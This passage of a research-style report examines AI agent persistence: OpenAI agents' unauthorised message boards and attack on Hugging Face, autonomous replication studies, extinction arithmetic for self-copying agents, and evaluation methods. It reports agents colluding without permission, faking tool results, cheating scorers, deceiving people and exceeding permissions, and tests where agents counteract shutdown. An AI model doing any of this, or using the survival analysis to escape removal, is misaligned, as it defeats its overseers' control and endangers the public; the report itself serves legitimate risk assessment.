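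Both findings fit OpenAI's explanation. The second could also be explained without special training, because an agent that runs longer has more time to find the board by chance. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same model with and without the persistence training, on the same tasks and budgets, and OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison. It is reasonable to treat the training as a contributing cause, alongside impossible tasks, large budgets and a server that let agents see one another's activity.

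Training for collaboration probably contributed as well. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, but in rare cases during training, agents left notes in shared systems and other agents found them. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

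This may help explain why a board reappeared so soon after OpenAI erased the first one. The rebuild removed the messages, but OpenAI had trained the internal model while the first board was in use, and erasing a server doesn't change a model's weights. The agents had to start their record again from nothing, but they may have kept the habit of looking for somewhere to store one. This explanation is plausible but not established, because PHASEONE10841's reasoning reads as though it worked out the idea for itself.

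### What the investigators could establish about motive

The two reports give slightly different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes it mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions, while METR concludes that the agents primarily wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 100 agents METR analysed from the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. METR classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

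The agents were trying to pass a test. METR found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people, although they often tried to get past automated security checks. It also found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and METR can't rule out that they misled its investigators. Some of the evidence was also unreliable because at least 96 transcripts contained tool results faked by the agents in them, though every case METR found was an obvious small-scale test.

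The investigators couldn't run the internal model. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact any information that wasn't already public, but METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The investigation didn't cover the boards that agents used in training, the reasons the behaviour arose, or anything after 13 July. The account of how training contributed therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

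### How close was this to loss of control?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It says its automatic review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they use the harness and instructions from its public products. This is fairly reassuring about those products, but much less so about research models, which OpenAI was running without the same safeguards.

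The attack may have been an outlier, but OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that another research team found a board with roughly 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents had started that month on an obscure German wiki. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, calling the attack "clear evidence" that the world doesn't know how to build such systems safely.

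The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks whether incidents like this, first discussed as agents finding ways around safeguards, support the stronger claim that AI systems may become difficult to control. The answer depends partly on what counts as control. OpenAI had started these agents and allowed them to run, so they don't fully fit the definition of a rogue deployment. But it hadn't permitted the attack and didn't know about it at the time. OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping the evaluation, but only if someone had realised in time that this was necessary.

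The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, finds the events of 19 July even more concerning. He describes three successive groups of agents, each emerging after OpenAI had wiped out the one before, with the third taking over part of OpenAI itself. The word "civilizations" suggests more unity among the groups than the evidence shows, but he has good reason to single out the last episode. OpenAI's systems held the message board, the compute and the running model, so an agent that controlled enough of those systems could take over the state that OpenAI still held.

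METR didn't investigate that episode, and OpenAI's report doesn't suggest that the agents used their new access to keep themselves running. According to the report's timeline, an agent captured the flag for one of the test's tasks at 17:34 that day, and responders began shutting down the evaluation three minutes later.

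## Autonomous replication and adaptation: the agent must keep itself running

OpenAI's agents never had to find a computer to run on or pay for one. An agent operating entirely alone would have to do everything that people or companies did to keep the system running in the other four cases. Researchers have studied this possibility since 2023 under the name autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). By August 2026 they had shown agents doing several parts of it in tests, but not all of it.

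### The 2023 threshold and why it left out stealing weights

The term comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from the organisation now called METR. They consider an AI system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
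- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Their main concern was that such a system would be very hard to assess, because once copies are running outside human control, an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of them might do over several years. The copies could spend their money on making more copies or training more capable successors. Even a fairly crude crime, such as ransomware, could do serious damage at that scale.

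The list doesn't require an agent to steal its own weights from the company that made it. Kinniment and colleagues left this out because they wanted the threshold to bound the risk even after a leak or a theft. Even if a company guards a model so well that the model could never copy its own weights, a spy or a dishonest employee might still take them. The model would then have its weights readily available, and the thief could train it further to survive on its own. A threshold that required the model to steal its own weights wouldn't measure the risk in this situation, and it would be of little use for open-weight models.

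The disadvantage is that a model could meet the threshold while having almost no chance of escaping. A company with excellent security could reasonably argue that its ARA-capable model is a less immediate danger than an equally capable model with public weights. An assessor needs to know both how likely the model is to escape and what it could do afterward.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all of which the researchers judged easier than autonomous replication and adaptation itself. One task was to set up an open model on a rented server, and another was to write a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine rebooted. Agents often failed to open their own accounts, so the researchers supplied accounts for most tasks. Even with this help, the agents completed only the easiest tasks.

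In one failure, an agent had to gather information about a particular student, who had volunteered for the test. It delegated the research without mentioning the student's university, although it had that detail, and the research covered a different person with the same name.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, but warned that their tests couldn't rule it out for the next generation of models.

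### Six jobs that people used to do

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a more precise description of an agent that needs nobody. A self-sovereign agent sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and it plans, decides and acts online without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

- operational independence: it works without real-time human oversight;
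- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough to keep going without a fixed human sponsor;
- persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself elsewhere, so no single party can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability: it changes its methods or tools when conditions change.

These properties turn "keeping itself running" into a list of jobs, most of which somebody else did in the earlier cases.

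| Job | Who did it in the earlier cases | Property it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Earn or obtain money | Active Site, GTG-1002's operators, Palisade, OpenAI | Resource autonomy |
| Rent or take compute | The same people and companies, except that Palisade's agents took further machines | Resource autonomy |
| Pass identity checks | Whoever opened the accounts | Resource autonomy |
| Repair failures | Mostly the people running the project | Operational independence and adaptive capability |
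| Keep the goal | The novice, the operators or a saved prompt | None; Qu and colleagues assume a fixed goal |
| Survive attempts at removal | Mostly unnecessary, because someone wanted the system running | Persistence |

Qu and colleagues' break-even condition requires an agent's expected revenue over a chosen period to cover the combined cost of model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. They cite one system that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, and an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Together, these figures would leave a profit of about $32. But they come from different systems, the $1 figure applies only to certain configurations, and one week's earnings don't show that an agent could keep covering its costs. On a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, leading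 agents completed only about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard.

Identity checks are an obstacle even for an agent with money, since it has no legal identity and can't easily open a bank account. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to use cryptocurrency and the services that accept it. This may solve the payment problem, but it limits the agent to those services and leaves it exposed if they start checking customers' identities.

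*OpenLife* (2026), an artificial life experiment, deployed six agents, each with an energy budget that every model call reduced. An agent counted as dead when its budget ran out, so each had to earn its continued operation. The agents directed their own daily activity, but they were far from self-sufficient because people created their accounts, repaired failures and made the system changes they requested.

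Keeping the goal differs slightly from the other jobs because it matters more for whether a harmful project continues than for whether the agent does. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue their developer's objective without rewriting it. In practice, the objective would have to survive every copy and every change the agent made to its own instructions. An agent that lost its objective might still keep running if it had some reason to pay its bills.

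Qu and colleagues also arrange the properties into four levels. At level 1, a person supplies the resources and can stop the agent by closing an account. At level 2, the agent earns enough to pay for its own resources but still depends on a particular host or account. At level 3, it can copy itself elsewhere, and at level 4 it can also rewrite its methods as conditions change. The order isn't strict, because an agent that breaks into computers, as Palisade's did, can copy itself without earning any money.

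A level 2 agent could be rich and still disappear if one company switched off one server. Reaching level 3 removes this weakness only if the copies last long enough to make more copies.

### The arithmetic of survival

Qu and colleagues say that a line of copies persists when it gains new copies faster than others take them down. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a small population can die out by chance.

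Suppose each running copy makes new copies at an average rate of *b* a day and disappears at an average rate of *d* a day. It might disappear because someone removes it, its money runs out or its machine fails. Let *q* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear.

The first thing to happen is either that the copy disappears, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or that it makes another, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). If it disappears, the line is over. If it makes another, there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability *q*². So:

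*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] × *q*²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*, and the smaller one is the probability that a single copy's line dies out. When *b* is at most *d*, the smaller solution is 1, so the population is certain to die out. When *b* is greater than *d*, it is *d*/*b*. A population that starts with *n* copies dies out only if all *n* lines do, which has probability (*d*/*b*)ⁿ.

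With *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05, each copy makes a new one about every ten days and lasts 20 days on average. Even though it copies itself twice as fast as it disappears, an agent that starts as a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out. Starting with ten copies reduces that chance to about 0.1%. The agent is more likely to die out if copying outpaces loss by a smaller margin.

| Copies made per day (*b*) | Losses per day (*d*) | Chance of dying out from one copy | Chance of dying out from ten copies |
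|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.1% |

Removing copies early is therefore far more effective than removing the same number later. Even a population that is certain to die out could do a lot of harm first, because extinction can be slow. If the rates were reversed, so that *b* was 0.05 and *d* was 0.10, a population of 1,000 would shrink by about 5% a day and take roughly 138 days to fall to an average of one.

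The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, but *b* would probably fall as the copies used up the easiest machines, and *d* would rise as defenders learned what to look for. An agent that learned from its failures could instead raise *b* and lower *d*.

It also assumes that copies disappear independently, so losing one doesn't make losing another more likely. Redundancy helped in roughly this way in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which released an AI-driven worm into an isolated virtual network. Individual agents' attacks often failed, but the worm as a whole was resilient because other copies could keep trying.

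A coordinated shutdown breaks this second assumption because one decision removes many copies together. If ten copies all rent servers from the same company, and there is a 20% chance that the company finds and closes every account at once, the chance of extinction is at least 20% instead of 0.1%. Starting with 100 copies wouldn't bring it below 20%. If the company made a similar attempt every month, the population would have only about a 7% chance of surviving a year, even without its ordinary losses.

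Copies can share other weaknesses. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which all the copies use one wallet that the developer can also access. The developer could empty it, leaving the copies unable to pay their bills. Separate wallets remove that weakness but cut the developer off from the profits, so Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to appear first.

Coordinating a shutdown may be difficult when the copies are spread across many companies and countries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as a population of agents outliving the task its owner deployed it for, and notes that no party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. A company that deploys agents can cap their number and total spending beforehand, but those limits are much less useful after copies have left its systems.

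Qu and colleagues go further and argue that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. This seems too strong, because controls that kept *b* at or below *d* would eventually eliminate any given population, even if no single removal was decisive. The controls would have to stay in place, though, because someone could launch another population.

### What the tests showed, from 2023 to March 2026

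Nobody has measured *b* or *d* for AI agents in the wild. Most of the available evidence is about whether an agent can do the separate jobs.

The longest record comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. In the institute's RepliBench tests, agents attempt simplified versions of tasks such as buying compute from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

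Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and did worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The gap between the strong results for money and the 2.5% success rate on freelance work is most likely due to the difference in tasks. Completing a simplified purchase or payment is much easier than producing work that a customer will accept.

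Palisade's experiment has since weakened the institute's finding about copying, at least for poorly defended targets. It affects the finding about keeping access less, because a new copy only had to answer one request.

In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated 15 February 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran each agent as a service on a cluster of machines while an automated process repeatedly shut down parts of that service, to test how the agent would respond. To complete the task, an agent had to notice the shutdowns, decide to counteract them, start at least one new instance, and then set up a separate deployment that the process wasn't shrinking.

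Of the 21 model variants, 18 detected the problem and chose to act in every run, but only seven completed the move to a separate deployment at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70%, which dropped to 40% with extended thinking turned on.

Several attempts failed because the agent kept poor track of what had already happened. One Qwen model kept enlarging the original deployment while the automated process kept shrinking it. Another set up a new deployment and immediately tried to create the same one again without checking whether the first attempt had worked. In one of its failed runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable new deployment. It then saw that the old one was still shrinking, apparently concluded from this that its work wasn't finished, and built another.

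These agents would have had trouble keeping themselves running, and the setup also made the task easier. They already had access to the cluster and didn't have to pay for it or prove who they were. The researchers had told them to keep the service continuously available, so moving to a new deployment was a way of following instructions. The test therefore gives very little evidence that an agent would try to preserve itself unprompted.

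The results were also out of date when published, because every model tested dated from May 2025 or earlier. Later models may well track their own deployments better, so the low scores are little reassurance about current ones. The test's omissions, such as money and identity, are a more lasting limitation.

In the same month, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models also couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Some of the evidence was already dated. The report's chart of replication tasks used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the report noted that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

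Its reasons have weakened since then, particularly the claim about longer tasks. METR found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on a shared project for several days, although OpenAI kept them running.

The conclusion has held up better than the reasons given for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, also says that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the International AI Safety Report for this, so it isn't an independent assessment. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review from the same month, found no confirmed cases of agents resisting shutdown or copying themselves outside controlled research. This is some evidence that independent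 agents aren't common, but a small population could escape notice.

### METR's judgement on rogue deployments

METR's assessment covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them.

METR judged that these agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were strong engineers but considerably weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary.

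An internal rogue deployment also avoids several of the tasks ARA requires. It can run on the company's own machines, so the company unknowingly provides the running model and pays for the compute. The agent doesn't have to earn money or pass an identity check. METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore compatible with the International AI Safety Report's view that sustained independent operation was not plausible.

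When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR had unusually good access, but the companies could redact what they had shared and could withdraw silently before approving any of their private information for publication. METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions despite these limits.

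The Hugging Face attack made the first half of the judgement more credible, because OpenAI's agents worked together without permission for days before the company realised what they had done. It tested the second half less, because those agents never had to withstand a determined attempt to shut them down. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so its March reassurance is a poor guide to models released since.

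### Why success at the parts doesn't establish survival

An agent that scores 60% across a set of tests might succeed at each task 60% of the time, or it might always succeed at six tasks in ten and never at the other four. If an agent needed all ten to survive on its own, the second would always fail, despite having the same average score.

An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time if it had one attempt at each. With three independent attempts at each step, this would rise to about 77%. Success therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can try again after a failure. It can usually rerun a program that crashed, but a failed identity check may close the account for good.

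When abilities are tested separately, researchers also tend to prepare the machine, supply whatever the previous step should have produced, and clean up afterwards. Outside a test, the agent has to do this itself, starting each step with whatever the earlier ones left. Suppose it earns $300 writing product descriptions but has no verified bank account, which the website requires to pay it and the server company requires of its customers. The agent might pass separate tests of earning money and renting a server and still run out of funds.

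An agent that runs for several months would have to renew passwords, replace broken tools and deal with suppliers that change their terms, all of which an agent that runs for a day might avoid. Qu and colleagues also expect small errors to accumulate over those months, because agents base later decisions on their own earlier output. An agent that rewrites its own tools might also break something that used to work.

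Component tests can underestimate an agent too. It may not need every component, since an agent that takes over computers doesn't have to rent them. It might also persuade or pay a person to do what it can't. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. An agent's failure on an identity test is therefore reassuring only if it has no other way to get what the identity check protects.

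A more convincing test would give an agent a small budget and a realistic but contained set of services, then leave it alone for several weeks. Researchers would count how often it lost a copy, replaced one or needed a human to rescue it. They could then estimate *b* and *d* and see how much the agent still depended on human help.

### How replication lost its place in company frameworks

The difficulty of testing replication as a whole also affects how companies regulate themselves. In late 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* covered replication under "model autonomy", one of its tracked risk categories. Version 2, from April 2025, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists ARA instead as one of five "Research Categories", along with long-range autonomy.

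OpenAI's reason was that these areas could pose risks of severe harm but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. It is still developing threat models and evaluations for them, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

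Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases required safeguards on a model's abilities, had used ARA as a threshold for stronger protection. The revised policy replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but wouldn't automatically trigger the stronger protection.

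Reactions to OpenAI's change were divided. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework for putting more emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises other parts of the document but calls the Research Categories a good addition. The praise makes sense if the alternative was to leave replication inside a broad autonomy category without clearly describing the threat.

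Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took the opposite view in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI should track replication at the top level even when it isn't tied to a particular harm. He thinks defending only against moves we can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially when the danger comes from autonomous systems.

OpenAI's position has some merit, because copying isn't harmful in itself and its framework already tracks several things that copies might do, such as cyberattacks. A threshold that nobody can measure also gives a company little guidance. But Kinniment and colleagues worried about ARA because it would make the eventual harm hard to specify, so requiring a specific harm before tracking replication excludes much of the original concern.

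The survival arithmetic also suggests that replication could meet the "irreversible" criterion suddenly. At the rates used earlier, a population's chance of dying out falls from one half to almost zero as it grows from one copy to ten, unless someone coordinates its removal. The stronger objections to tracking replication are that sustained replication hasn't yet looked plausible and that nobody has a good way to measure it. Both could change as models improve and evaluators run longer tests.

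OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still covers the wider concern, loss of control, as one of four areas with risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Replication's place in the Preparedness Framework could also change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising that framework. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason for strengthening containment throughout training, when an agent trying to leave would still depend on OpenAI's machines.

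## Which persistence capabilities each arrangement requires

A chatbot coaching a novice needs only a couple of persistence capabilities, but an agent that has left its developer's machines needs nearly all of them, because nobody else has a reason to provide them.

In the table below, "the AI" means the AI has to provide the capability, and any other name shows who or what provides it. The first column covers a coached novice working towards a real weapon, so it includes problems that Active Site's participants never faced. The third covers Palisade's experiment as the researchers ran it.

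| Capability | Coached novice | GTG-1002 | Self-copying agent | Hugging Face attack | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a user's account | The AI | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Resuming from its own notes | The novice's notebook | The AI | Not needed | The AI | The AI |
| Noticing and correcting errors | The AI | The operators | The AI | The AI | The AI |
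| Keeping the goal | The novice | The operators | The saved prompt | The AI | The AI |
| Keeping access | The novice | The AI | Not needed | The AI | The AI |
| Paying for and maintaining its own operation | The novice and the AI company | The operators and Anthropic | The AI | OpenAI | The AI |
| Surviving opposition | The novice | The operators | Not needed | Not needed | The AI |

The first and last columns agree on only one capability that the AI must provide, which is noticing and correcting errors.

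Some of these marks are open to dispute. The AI has to work out from a novice's description that something is wrong, because she may not know what a healthy culture looks like. Someone who could recognise and fix most problems wouldn't need much coaching. But the novice looks at the cells herself, so one could also say that she notices the errors.

For GTG-1002, the operators get that mark because Claude often overstated its findings and somebody had to check them. If the operators reviewed its work mainly to keep control of the campaign, the mark should go to the AI. The AI's mark for resuming from notes is also uncertain, since ordinary code may have tracked the campaign and given each session a self-contained task. The mark for access is more certain, because Claude collected, tested and listed the stolen credentials, even though the operators decided when to use them.

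Palisade's agents took over machines and started the model's software, but they didn't have to pay rent or keep a copy running after its first reply, so their mark for operation covers only part of what operation requires. Outside the laboratory, they would also face defenders, which would change the last row.

In the Hugging Face attack, the AI counts as the one keeping the goal because the agents chose their shared project and kept passing it on. They didn't have to survive opposition, in the sense used here, because OpenAI started shutting down the evaluation only after the attack had ended.

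### Why noticing a failure may matter more than remembering

If a project has ten steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of finishing with one attempt per step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Now let the agent make up to three attempts at each step. It tries again only if it notices that it failed. Otherwise it carries on from a broken step and the project fails. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the agent catches a failure. A further attempt follows only when an attempt fails and the agent catches it, which has probability *r* = (1 − *p*) × *c*. The chance of getting one step right is then

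*s* = *p* × (1 + *r* + *r*²)

and the chance of finishing all ten steps is *s*¹⁰.

| Attempts allowed per step | Failures noticed | Chance of completing a step | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Makes no difference | 60% | 0.6% |
| Three | All | 93.6% | 52% |
| Three | Half | 74.4% | 5% |
| Unlimited | Half | 75% | 6% |

Allowing unlimited attempts instead of three barely helps an agent that detects only half its failures, because it doesn't retry after the ones it misses.

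Better memory can also help, but mostly after the agent has noticed a failure. Suppose the agent remembers what it tried, so its second attempt at a step succeeds 70% of the time and its third 80%. If it notices every failure, its chance of finishing rises from 52% to 78%. If it notices only half of them, the chance rises from 5% to 7%.

The agent still needs some memory, because it may never finish if it loses track of its current step or the results of earlier ones. But once it can keep a basic record, catching a few more failures could easily be worth more than storing a lot more detail.

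An experiment on hacking agents gives this some support. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested an open-weight model on 36 problems from a competition for high school students. A single attempt solved 58% of them on average. Repeated attempts raised the share solved, even though the agent started each one with an empty memory, because a program could immediately confirm a correct answer. The agent did even better when the model rewrote its own instructions after reading its last failed attempt. Wei and colleagues improved performance by more than 40% relative to the starting point with about eight hours of processing on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36.

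*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, attributes the growth in that measure mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This explanation fits the calculation but doesn't separate noticing a mistake from knowing how to fix it.

Hacking and programming are favourable cases because an agent can check its results, such as whether a login worked. In METR's November 2026 tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent that can't tell a useful design from a useless one would have a low *c* on that step, however good its notes were.

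The calculation generously assumes that steps are independent and that the agent can retry a failed step under the same conditions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a ten-step project drew its steps at random from such tasks, even unlimited retries couldn't raise the chance of finishing above (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, because the project would almost always include a step the agent can't do.

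### When there is no second attempt

Wei and colleagues call an environment "stateful" if it keeps the effects of earlier actions and an attacker can't reset it. The term describes the target, not who holds the project's state. Their examples include a login page that locks an account after several failures and a website that blocks an intruder's address. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can restore the starting conditions or practise on identical copies, as when studying a program on their own computer. Wei and colleagues allow many attempts in non-stateful environments but only one in stateful ones.

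Real projects usually mix steps that can be retried with steps that can't. If all ten steps allow three attempts and every failure is noticed, the chance of finishing is 52%. It drops to 33% if one of the steps allows only a single attempt, and to about 6% if five do.

Attackers can partly get around this by rehearsing. Wei and colleagues describe an adversary that studies a target, builds a copy and improves its agent on the copy before making one real attempt. GTG-10007's agents similarly tested ideas on laboratory copies of a product. Rehearsal helps only as far as the copy resembles the target, and an intruder may not know how the target's staff will react.

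The Hugging Face agents' tripwires were another way to get retries. Each agent could observe the scorer only once, but that limited a group of hundreds much less.

Agents in a group can also use up each other's chances. If ten copies of an agent try the same stolen password, the first few failures may lock the account for all of them.

In a laboratory, materials often limit how many times someone can try. Active Site's participants could retry freely, but a real novice with one small vial of a reagent and no safe way to order more might get only one attempt at anything that used it up.

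### What a failed test can rule out

If a model can't resume a project after a reset, even with good external memory and a suitable harness, that is some reassurance about an agent working alone, because nobody would be there to tell it where it left off. This applies more to long projects than to spreading. Palisade's copies needed almost no record of what earlier copies had done, so a model that can't resume a project could still copy itself.

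The same failure is weak evidence about the risk from a coached novice, who can check her notebook and explain the situation to the AI again. It is also weak reassurance about an operation like GTG-1002, because the operators could brief each session themselves. The AI would save them less labour, but the campaign could continue.

If a model fails to coach a novice, an assessor can learn little from this about how it would perform as an agent working alone. The model may have misunderstood the novice's incomplete account, or the novice may have handled the sample badly or chosen the worse of two suggestions. These problems would not affect an agent that reads its own files and runs its own programs. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better without a novice.

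If the coaching failed because the model designed the wrong DNA sequence, an agent working without the novice would run into the same problem. An assessor should therefore separate mistakes about the subject from mistakes about the project's current state.

METR acknowledged the gap between these kinds of test in an early example protocol for assessing autonomous AI. The protocol tests for systems that can do harmful work from start to finish without people being the bottleneck, even if a person gave the original instruction. METR said the protocol wouldn't catch a model whose advice greatly increased the number of people able to create an engineered pandemic, and recommended separate evaluations for such risks.

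### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. METR normally gives an agent six attempts at each task, fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time humans take, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The experts average about five years of relevant experience but are new to the project. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer.

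Long tasks require an agent to keep track of its work. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. But METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

By 2026, the tests could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A model with an 80% chance of completing each four-hour step, and no retries, would complete ten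 in a row about 11% of the time.

Cheating makes some newer models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs where the model exploited bugs or broke the task's rules. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

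Equal multiples on the scale aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Results from real work are much lower. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that by October 2026 its agents, working alone, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes from Google's. His comparison with METR also mixes two kinds of worker, since a specialist in the relevant field may be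 up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. That difference can't fully explain the gaps he finds, which are more than thirtyfold.

How much the horizon matters depends on the arrangement:

- For a coached novice it matters very little, since she breaks the project into short questions herself. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, not laboratory work.
- For an operation like GTG-1002, it needs to cover the longest stretch between approvals. Claude worked for up to six hours at a time, but agents are usually several times faster than people, so six hours of machine time could be days of human work.
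- A self-copying agent needs a horizon long enough for one hop, however long the chain.
- For agents sharing a message board, one agent's horizon may underestimate the group, because a fresh agent can take over. METR's original tasks didn't involve working with other agents at all.
- For an agent keeping itself running, the horizon is the most relevant of the five, but it may flatter the agent.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's measure about whether AI will transform work or threaten people. He relies on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, such as automatic scoring, loose resource limits and few penalties for mistakes. His conclusion is too strong for our purposes, because a model that can't finish a self-contained hour-long task is unlikely to manage its own servers for months. But an independent agent would lack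 the conditions on that list, since it would have a tight budget, face opponents and make some mistakes it couldn't undo.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports the same conclusion. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. An agent that had to keep its own model running would need some of this coding skill, though a small agent could use standard software instead.

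### Two matched tests of the same project

None of these measures isolates the effect of who carries the state. Researchers could do so by running one harmless project in two ways.

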